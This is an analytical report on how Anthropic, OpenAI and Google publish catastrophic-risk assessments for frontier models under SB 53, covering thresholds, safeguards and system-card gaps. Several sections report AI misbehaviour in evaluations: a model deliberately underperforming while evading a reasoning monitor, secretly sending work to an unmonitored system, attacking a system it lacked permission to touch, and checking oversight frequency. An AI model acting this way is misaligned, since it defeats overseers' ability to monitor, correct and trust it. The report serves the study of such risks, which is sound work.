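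**Cyberattacks.** Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had tested. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model then on general release. Anthropic nevertheless placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1. Anthropic added a two-stage filter to Fable 5. A detector screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and a second model reviews whatever the detector flags. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic calls breaking these safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible.

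### The releases that followed

Anthropic kept using the same thresholds through the autumn, and its decisions changed very little. The table uses the June system card for Fable 5 and the summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub for the other models.

| Release | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research | Alignment risk | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | CB-1, not CB-2 | Not crossed | Very low | Weapons filters and limits on biology research |
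| Fable 5.1, September | CB-1, not CB-2 | Not crossed | Low | Weapons filters and limits on biology research |
| Opus 5.5, September | CB-1, not CB-2 | Not crossed | Low | Weapons filters and limits on biology research |
| Sonnet 5.5, September | CB-1, not CB-2 | Not crossed | Low | Weapons filters |
| Haiku 5.5, October | CB-1, not CB-2 | Not crossed | Low | Weapons filters |

The latest release in this line came on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June, with one underlying model and strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Organisations doing beneficial work in those two fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

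The system card's structure has also stayed much the same, judging by the section-by-section review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card's risk chapters start with biological threats, AI research and alignment risk, then turn to cyberattacks. Under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz objects to the treatment of autonomy threat model 2. Its threshold is the hardest for an outsider to check, since so much of the evidence comes from inside the company.

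### Claude Sonnet 5.5, item by item

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, is an example of how Anthropic handles a model that does not extend what its models can do. Anthropic (2026) gives its risk conclusions in a short section of the model's Transparency Hub entry, and they can be matched to SB 53's list of risk summaries.

Anthropic assessed three kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and harm from the model acting in unintended ways. It says it did so under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

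Anthropic's risk assessment treats Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1. According to the assessment, the model does not reach the higher thresholds for new weapons or automated research, and its alignment risk is low. The model scored 167.93 on the capability index, compared with 169.12 for Opus 5.5.

**Outside evaluators.** The section on catastrophic risk names none.

Anthropic deployed the model with the same filters against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, a model from July. It did not add the broader limits on biology research that apply to Opus 5.5. It refers readers to its latest Risk Report for more on the safeguards.

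This summary is clear, and someone without a technical background could follow it. Its main weakness is that a reader can easily miss how much of it depends on other models.

| Conclusion | Evidence from Sonnet 5.5 itself | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as CB-1 | Three automated tests, with scores close to Opus 5.5 | None cited |
| New-weapons threshold not reached | Weak performance on long, open-ended research tasks | Opus 5.5 does not reach it |
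| Automated-research threshold not reached | Capability index score | Opus 5.5 does not reach it |
| Alignment risk is low | Tests of whether it can do harmful work unnoticed | The August Risk Report, which set the general level |

### When a comparison is good enough

Anthropic argues that Sonnet 5.5 does not cross the two higher thresholds because Opus 5.5 does not cross them and Sonnet 5.5 is no more capable than Opus 5.5. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and this reasoning spares Anthropic from repeating expensive trials with human experts for every model it sells.

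For automated research, the first premise seems well supported. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on real engineering problems that its staff had already solved, and the model scored 55.8%. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

The second premise depends partly on the index. The 1.19-point gap is small compared with the 95% confidence interval Anthropic gave for Mythos 5 in June, which was about eight points wide. If the September scores are about as uncertain, the index can't establish that Opus 5.5 is the stronger model. The argument doesn't require it to be stronger, because if Sonnet 5.5 were equal to Opus 5.5, it would still fall well short of the research threshold.

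A single index describes biology less well, because it can hide large differences between fields. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it is weaker at most other tasks. Anthropic itself reports this result and explains that Haiku struggled to use its predictions in new designs.

Anthropic also ranks Sonnet 5.5 inconsistently. In the Sonnet entry, it estimates that the model's ability to help develop new weapons is similar to or below that of Opus 5. In the Haiku entry, it places Haiku "below" Opus 5 and "well below" a group that includes Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. This may be loose drafting, or it may be because the Haiku passage discusses only biological weapons. The inconsistency matters because the comparison with Opus 5 appears to be Anthropic's reason for giving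 Sonnet 5.5 the narrower safeguards.

Comparison with a stronger model is least reliable for alignment risk, because a weaker model can behave worse. Anthropic says in the Haiku entry that a less capable model can still pose this risk, and it therefore ran separate tests on Sonnet 5.5. The model almost never managed to do hidden work undetected when a monitoring system could read its reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5.

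Anthropic also relied on comparison for other releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk summary by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated weapons tests, without human experts or participants, because the model was not at the frontier. By contrast, the June card stressed that Mythos 5 was too capable for this shortcut and that Anthropic had evaluated the research threshold directly.

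SB 53 doesn't forbid the practice, and a comparison with a stronger model can be an assessment if the developer's framework allows it. But an error in assessing the stronger model can then carry over to the weaker ones. If Anthropic had misjudged Opus 5.5, it would probably have misjudged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in the same way.

### Two frameworks and one set of tests

The Transparency Hub lists these conclusions under the heading "RSP Evaluations", which refers to the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but SB 53 holds Anthropic to its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework, by contrast, covers cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation, and all four types of weapon in the statute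 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, its list of risks did not include harmful manipulation.

| Risk | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Sonnet 5.5 Hub entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | CB-1, not CB-2 | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No section | Not mentioned |
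| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Tier 1 | No tier given |
| Loss of control | Yes, as misaligned AI | Yes | Very low risk | Low risk |
| Automated research | Yes | Yes, according to the card | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No section with that name | Not mentioned |

The system cards do better than the Hub on this. Anthropic wrote in the April card for Mythos Preview that the card covered tests relating to both frameworks. In the June card, Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2 as thresholds "under our RSP and FCF", meaning the two frameworks. For those risks, the heading on the Hub hardly matters because the same test and threshold apply under both.

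Cyber offence is different because its tiers exist only in the compliance framework. In the June card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 falls within "the lower category of risk set out in our Frontier Compliance Framework". The card gives many test results but little explanation of why they add up to Tier 1. The sections on biology and AI research each end with a conclusion that weighs the evidence, but the cyber chapter does not. This gap matters because an autonomous cyberattack is one of the few harms SB 53 lists by name.

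The June card has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it focuses primarily on chemical and biological risks with the largest consequences. There may be good reasons to think a language model adds less to nuclear danger, since getting the material is a major obstacle. A sentence stating the result of that assessment would be enough to address this omission.

The card has no section named for harmful manipulation either. The closest is a section in the chapter on agents about malicious influence campaigns. This omission probably matters less under SB 53, because the statute's list of incidents does not include persuasion or propaganda. It could still matter under the requirement to summarise other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework.

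Anthropic's system cards are inconsistent in how they refer to the compliance framework. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published three weeks after the June card for Fable 5, says in its executive summary that Anthropic tested the model's risk in the areas "outlined in our RSP" and does not name the compliance framework in that sentence. The tests may well have been the same, but SB 53's penalties apply only to the compliance framework, so readers have good reason to ask which document a result belongs to.

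The Hub entry for Sonnet 5.5 gives no cyber tier, so it would be incomplete as a standalone transparency report. The system card has to supply the tier. Anthropic could fix most of the confusion by renaming the heading and adding a line for each category in the compliance framework, including those where it found little to report.

### What the cards leave to the Risk Reports

Anthropic presents part of its argument about risk outside its system cards, in Risk Reports that it publishes under the voluntary policy. Each report covers all the company's models at the time of publication. Anthropic says it issues the reports every three to six months and gives them to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over board appointments. It also says the reports are subject to review by independent outside parties.

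Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to assess the overall level of risk from its models, based on what they can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. It uses system cards to explain whether and how a new model changes that assessment. In both cases, internal experts write up their findings and receive feedback before Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

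Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5, released in June, as "very low" and that of Sonnet 5.5 as "low", which is a higher level of risk. It attributes the change to an increase in its general risk estimate, not to anything it found in Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic had raised that estimate in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, because recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain how its models behave.

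The August report sets out the argument as a series of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from misbehaviour it already knows about. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The Hub entry for Sonnet 5.5 includes none of this, only the word "low" and a short explanation.

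This division of labour makes sense for a company that releases a model every few weeks, because most of the argument doesn't change between releases. It fits SB 53 less well, because the law requires risk summaries for every new frontier model, including weaker ones. The voluntary policy requires a new published risk analysis only when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those Anthropic has already analysed in public. Anthropic has published conclusions for its weaker models anyway, so the difference has had little practical effect so far.

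Timing is a bigger problem. In June, Anthropic wrote that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from new weapons was low but higher than for any earlier model, and left a fuller discussion of the remaining risk to a forthcoming Risk Report. The law requires only a summary at release, and Anthropic probably complied. But Fable 5 was already on sale, and the next Risk Report did not come out until August.

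Anthropic also doesn't necessarily add these updates to the system cards. The August report covers Mythos 5 by name, but the model's June card, whose changelog ends on 25 June, still gives the alignment risk as "very low", a rating Anthropic has since abandoned.

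## OpenAI's published risk assessments

OpenAI also tests its models under its own voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do the research that produces better models. OpenAI rates each model as below High, High or Critical in each category, and applies stronger safeguards at the higher levels.

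For the two categories that mainly concern misuse, the levels mean roughly this:

- **High, biology and chemistry:** the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.
- **Critical, biology and chemistry:** the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.
- **High, cybersecurity:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
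- **Critical, cybersecurity:** the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) rated that model below High in cybersecurity but said the company expected later models to reach that level soon. By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a general-purpose model with High-level cyber safeguards, which built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex.

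| Release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Treated as High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Treated as High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
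| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November | High | Critical | Below High |

### GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 family consists of the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three models the same ratings, but OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities. At the US government's request, OpenAI had first offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners. Sol and Terra were the first models for which OpenAI used detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. If the activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

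OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, gives comparison scores for Sol. Sol was well short of the Critical marks on two older tests of biological design. It picked out working protein binders in 7.6% of cases, against a mark of 30%, and its DNA designs beat those of a standard design program 13.7% of the time, against a mark of 90%. It came closer on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.529 against a mark of 0.600. In cybersecurity, Sol turned at most 30.3% of the known flaws in the ExploitGym benchmark into working attacks.

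The line between High and Critical depends heavily on how much a human helps. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used a specialised version of the model to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could chain them to escape the browser's sandbox. This closely resembles the Critical definition, but OpenAI did not count any model before GPT-6 Astra as Critical. One likely reason is that researchers were directing the work.

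In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called the card for the limited preview "a light read" and complained that OpenAI leaves out much that Anthropic includes. The September card is long, and its chapter on preparedness begins on page 71.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized.

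A more informative test used only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month. Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra in a laboratory against a widely used browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to build an attack on the operating system that gave it higher privileges than it should have had.

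These results are impressive, but the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two trials against such systems in any detail. The outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI nonetheless wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold. I think this was a cautious decision based on strong but incomplete evidence, and probably the right one, since the alternative was to apply the weaker safeguards to a model that can break into a current browser.

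**Biology and chemistry.** OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to assess the High level. Astra refused many questions. Refusals lower its score but don't show that it lacks the knowledge, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Score | Upper bound | OpenAI's mark for High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
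| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts Astra as passing three of the four tests. On raw scores, Astra would pass only two, because it passes the hands-on knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because they may have become too easy for models.

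For the Critical level, OpenAI used the virus-shell test and three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra fell short on all four. It scored 0.528 on virus shells, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 for predicting how mutations change a human protein, and a version without safety training scored 0.45 against 0.75 for predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells. The last test involved predicting how a virus that infects bacteria evolves. Lower scores are better on this test, and the best result was 12.58 against a mark of 9.40.

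OpenAI says it found these marks difficult to set. For the three new tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests cover only part of the Critical definition. All four require the model to make predictions about biology, but none requires it to run a weapons project from start to finish, which is the other way to reach Critical.

**Self-improvement.** In the main test, Astra had to find 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 78.05%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. Other tests covered writing fast code for OpenAI's chips, training small language models and winning data-science competitions. OpenAI points out that training a small model does not show that Astra can run training at the largest scale.

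OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, scans conversations with automated monitors, and restricts or bans accounts that show a pattern of abuse. Without those monitors, Astra resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking older models.

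Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards for ordinary users, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

OpenAI also guards against Astra launching an attack that nobody asked for. A monitoring system reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. The system cannot pause some API requests from developers, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm could occur before the system reacts. Internally, OpenAI encrypted the model's files and required new versions to pass an alignment test before staff could use them.

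### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High in self-improvement.

The rating for Sol may matter as much as the one for Astra, because it shows that Critical cyber ability spread from OpenAI's most powerful model to its everyday one within about eleven weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as a model for everyday work, and Sol's predecessor was below Critical in September.

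The unchanged biology rating is consistent with outside evidence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability.

OpenAI also changed how it presents its assessments. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the preparedness assessment near the front and has separate headings for the tests OpenAI used to decide a level and for "additional informational assessments". This makes it easier to see which evidence a rating depends on. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) also shows a section on threat modelling for AI self-improvement. The September card had such sections only for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity.

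### What "treated as High" means

OpenAI has used this phrase about almost every recent model. It means that OpenAI applies High-level safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI can use it without having shown that the model can do what the definition describes.

The reason is that these tests, like Anthropic's AI research tasks, can help rule out an ability but can't prove that a model has it. Real laboratory work involves much more than answering questions. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI called excellent results on all three of its cyber tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. To settle the matter in biology, OpenAI would need trials in which novices do real laboratory work with and without the model. It says more such trials could still change its conclusion about Astra.

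When OpenAI says it is treating a model as High, readers can safely infer that the High-level safeguards apply. The phrase doesn't give the probability that the model has reached the threshold, or distinguish a borderline model from one far above it. For example, OpenAI treats both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in cybersecurity, but Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench and Luna scored 43.4%, and Luna exploited none of the recently disclosed flaws.

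It is also unclear what would lead OpenAI to rate a model below High. GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the four biology marks and scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests, yet OpenAI still treats it as High. OpenAI says it makes such decisions through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so there is no fixed number of tests to pass. I think this is defensible because a fixed rule would give false precision to tests that OpenAI itself considers flawed, but it means outsiders can't work out the rating from the scores.

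OpenAI's wording is also inconsistent. In the chapter on preparedness, OpenAI first writes that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, then a few paragraphs later that it is "treating" Astra as High as a precaution. In the July card, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, while an August statement quoted by Help Net Security describes the model as "assessed as High". The explanation of the test results is a better guide than the choice of verb.

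The precaution is useful because a mistaken High rating leads to some users' requests being refused, while a mistaken low rating could do far more harm. It is less clear that OpenAI applies the same caution at the Critical level in biology, where it treats scores below four uncertain thresholds as enough to keep the lower safeguards.

### Which framework applied before May

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Neither the framework nor the announcement identifies the document that served as OpenAI's SB 53 framework before that date.

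OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 between January and May was almost certainly the Preparedness Framework. That policy was already public, it set thresholds and safeguards, and OpenAI's cards used its levels throughout the period. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. If the Preparedness Framework did not count, OpenAI had no published framework during those months, which would have broken the law. OpenAI also counts the yearly review of the new framework from the date SB 53 took effect, which suggests that it considers the duty to have begun then.

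The Preparedness Framework is the standard for checking the system cards of models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex, whose release led to a public dispute. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI must follow the Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI notes that its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently from SB 53 and does not depend on the law's compute thresholds. The policy remains in use, and the new framework refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI decides on a release. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may no longer be enforceable under SB 53, although a court could decide that this reference makes some of the older policy part of the new framework.

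### Levels in the cards, tiers in the framework

The Frontier Governance Framework has four risk categories, three of which have numbered tiers. System cards published after May still use the labels High and Critical, so readers have to match those labels to the tiers themselves.

| Framework category | Tiers | Nearest Preparedness levels | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | Tier 2 is High, Tier 3 is Critical | Critical, so Tier 3 |
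| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1 to 3 | Tier 2 is High, Tier 3 is Critical, for biology and chemistry | Treated as High, so Tier 2 |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3 | Partly covered by self-improvement | No tier given |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | No section |

For cyber offence, the tiers are simple to translate because OpenAI copied the definition of Tier 3 almost word for word from the Critical level. OpenAI's tier numbers don't match other companies', though. Its Tier 1 includes models that add nothing to publicly available material, while Anthropic's Tier 1, where Anthropic placed Mythos 5, starts with models that give meaningful help in an attack.

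The weapons tiers also follow the Preparedness levels closely. For Tier 2, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a model could reach that tier even if it adds little to what someone can do today with other AI models.

The category's name includes radiological and nuclear weapons, but the definitions of its upper tiers omit them. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that fissile material is hard to get, and it promises more research. The explanation is reasonable and more than Anthropic gave in its June card, but OpenAI did not repeat it in the card for Astra.

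OpenAI offers the least support for its assessment of **manipulation**. It dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and the new framework brings a version of it back, probably because the EU code of practice requires it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that watching for influence campaigns after release works better than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, since a campaign depends on fake accounts and distribution as well as on good text. But monitoring after release can't give the public any information on the day a model comes out. SB 53 probably doesn't require OpenAI to do more.

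### Loss of control without a tier

The gap on loss of control is more serious, because SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as one of its harms. OpenAI commits in its framework to estimating the severity and probability of this risk. The September card presents relevant evidence in long chapters on alignment and on how well monitors can catch misbehaviour, but OpenAI never uses it to assign a tier or an overall level of risk.

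Much of the evidence is encouraging. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, it gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left a shortcut in a system they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this test covers only one kind of situation. Astra also showed signs more often than Sol of knowing that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

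The evidence on monitoring is worse. OpenAI told both models to deliberately give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this in secret.

This finding also weakens the biology assessment. OpenAI kept Astra below Critical because it scored too low on four tests, but a model that can fail tests undetected could in principle score low deliberately. Nothing in the card suggests that Astra did this. A version without the usual safety training got similar results, so ordinary refusals do not explain the low scores. Both versions could still have failed deliberately if they had the same hidden aim.

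I think Astra falls somewhere between Tier 1 and Tier 2. Tier 2 describes a model that is about as capable as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning, and in one case it secretly sent work to an unmonitored system while a monitor with full access was running. However, monitors with full access caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts, and Astra could not hide the reasoning it needed for difficult problems. OpenAI has far more evidence than it published and could presumably judge Astra's tier better.

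OpenAI does have an excuse, since the framework describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. That exception matters for the November rating of GPT-6.2 Astra. If High in self-improvement corresponds to Tier 2, the model has reached at least part of that tier for loss of control. The November card's headings still use High and Critical, so readers have to make this connection themselves.

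### The GPT-6 Astra card, item by item

The table compares the September card with three of the four risk summaries SB 53 requires, omitting the one on outside evaluators. "Implied" means a reader can work out the answer from other material in the card.

| Required summary | What the card contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments: biology and chemistry | Tests, marks and threat models | Stated |
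| Assessments: cybersecurity | Tests, expert trials and threat models | Stated |
| Assessments: radiological and nuclear | Nothing | Missing |
| Assessments: loss of control | Chapters on alignment and monitoring | Implied |
| Link to the Frontier Governance Framework | The preparedness chapter names only the older policy | Missing |
| Results: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | A level for each, with reasons | Stated |
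| Results: loss of control | Comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, no tier | Implied |
| Results: risk left after safeguards | A decision that the safeguards are sufficient | Implied |
| Other steps: internal review | Recommendation by a safety group, decision by leadership | Stated |
| Other steps: safeguards and security | Long descriptions | Stated |
| Other steps: when the decision would no longer hold | An unspecified limit on weaker monitoring | Mostly missing |

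OpenAI does more on cybersecurity than the law seems to require. Its threat models include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses. These are close to the scale of harm in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the card explains who might attempt them and which safeguards should stop them.

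Under the framework, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm after safeguards and documents why the remaining risk is acceptable. For Astra, it did this in an internal Safeguards Report and published a summary without the details that could help attackers. The summary describes the safeguards at length and records that OpenAI's leadership found them sufficient, but it does not rate the remaining risk. Anthropic does give such a rating, using words such as "low" and "very low". Those words are vague, but they let readers see when a company has become more worried.

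The framework also requires OpenAI to document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. In the card, OpenAI comes closest to this by promising not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It does not say what the limit is, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a later model had crossed it. This may still be enough to comply with SB 53, which requires only a summary.

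## Risk assessments published by Google, Meta, xAI and other large developers

Google, Meta and xAI also test their models for catastrophic risk and publish some information about the results. The amount varies a lot, even between releases by the same company. In February 2026, Google covered five kinds of risk in under three pages of its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight months later, its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon was more than 90 pages long.

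### Google's short card and long report

Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its plans for safeguards, and that its model cards summarise them.

Google followed this arrangement in November 2025, when it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) alongside the model's card. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it wrote a new card and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the evaluations and safeguards. After Google revised its framework in April 2026, its frontier safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

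On release day, readers had both a card and a long report, but the report was three months old and covered a weaker model. Readers could use it to learn how Google designs its tests, but not why several results changed between the two models.

### What Google found in Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google measures risk against critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risk unless Google adds safeguards. Each level has a lower alert threshold that serves as an early warning. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will reach the critical level. It calls this margin a "safety buffer". Google also runs tests when it detects a significant jump in capability, so the assumption should hold as long as Google notices the jump in time.

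Google focused its tests on Deep Think, a mode in which the model does more computing before it answers. Google DeepMind reports these results in the card:

| Risk domain | Finding | Number given | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accurate and actionable information, but critical stages lack new or complete instructions | None | Not reached | Not reached |
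| Cyberattacks | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | None | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Same as Gemini 3 Pro | Up to 3.6 times the odds of changing a belief | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 3 Pro | Average score of 1.27, up from 1.04 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment | Similar at stealth, better at understanding its own situation | Almost 100% on three challenges | Not reached | Not reached |

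Google gives no figures for two domains, weapons and cyberattacks, both of which SB 53 names in its definition of catastrophic risk. It does give figures for manipulation and AI research, which probably fall outside that definition. Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary. That seems fair for weapons and cyberattacks but a little harsh for the other domains.

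The manipulation figure of 3.6 is a ratio of odds, not of the number of people persuaded. For example, if material written without AI changed the minds of 20% of readers, the odds would be one to four. Multiplying those odds by 3.6 gives 0.9 to one, or about 47% of readers. Google reports 3.6 as the highest ratio it measured, so the typical effect was presumably smaller.

Google tested AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from METR on which a score of 1 matches a human reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google concluded that the average was still below its alert threshold.

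The card doesn't give the value of that threshold or any other. A reader can see that the model beats the human reference solutions on average and that Google isn't concerned, but not whether the next model would need a score of 1.3 or 3 to trigger the warning. OpenAI did publish such thresholds for GPT-6 Astra.

The misalignment tests are exploratory and cover stealth (the ability to act without detection) and situational awareness (how well a model understands the setting it runs in). Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Judging by its name, one of these, "oversight frequency", tests whether a model can work out how often it is being checked, which could help it misbehave between checks. Google judged the model to be below the alert threshold because it performed inconsistently on other challenges.

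Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyber risk, so Google could no longer rely on the safety buffer and had to test Gemini 3.1 Pro more directly. It found that the new model was more capable than its predecessor but still gave attackers less help than the critical level requires. Google also found that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of the extra computing. It adds that Deep Think showed no greater ability even with a lot of computing, which matters because a rich attacker might not care about cost.

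This reasoning is useful, which makes the missing numbers more frustrating. Google reports that the model has improved in a domain where the early warning has already been triggered, but readers can't tell how much safety margin remains.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card probably satisfies SB 53's requirement to summarise the assessments and their results, since the law sets no minimum level of detail. It gives less detail on the other steps Google took under its framework. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google writes only that it continues to deploy mitigations, and the card's general section on risks and mitigations refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Readers have to assume that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same safeguards as Gemini 3 Pro had in November.

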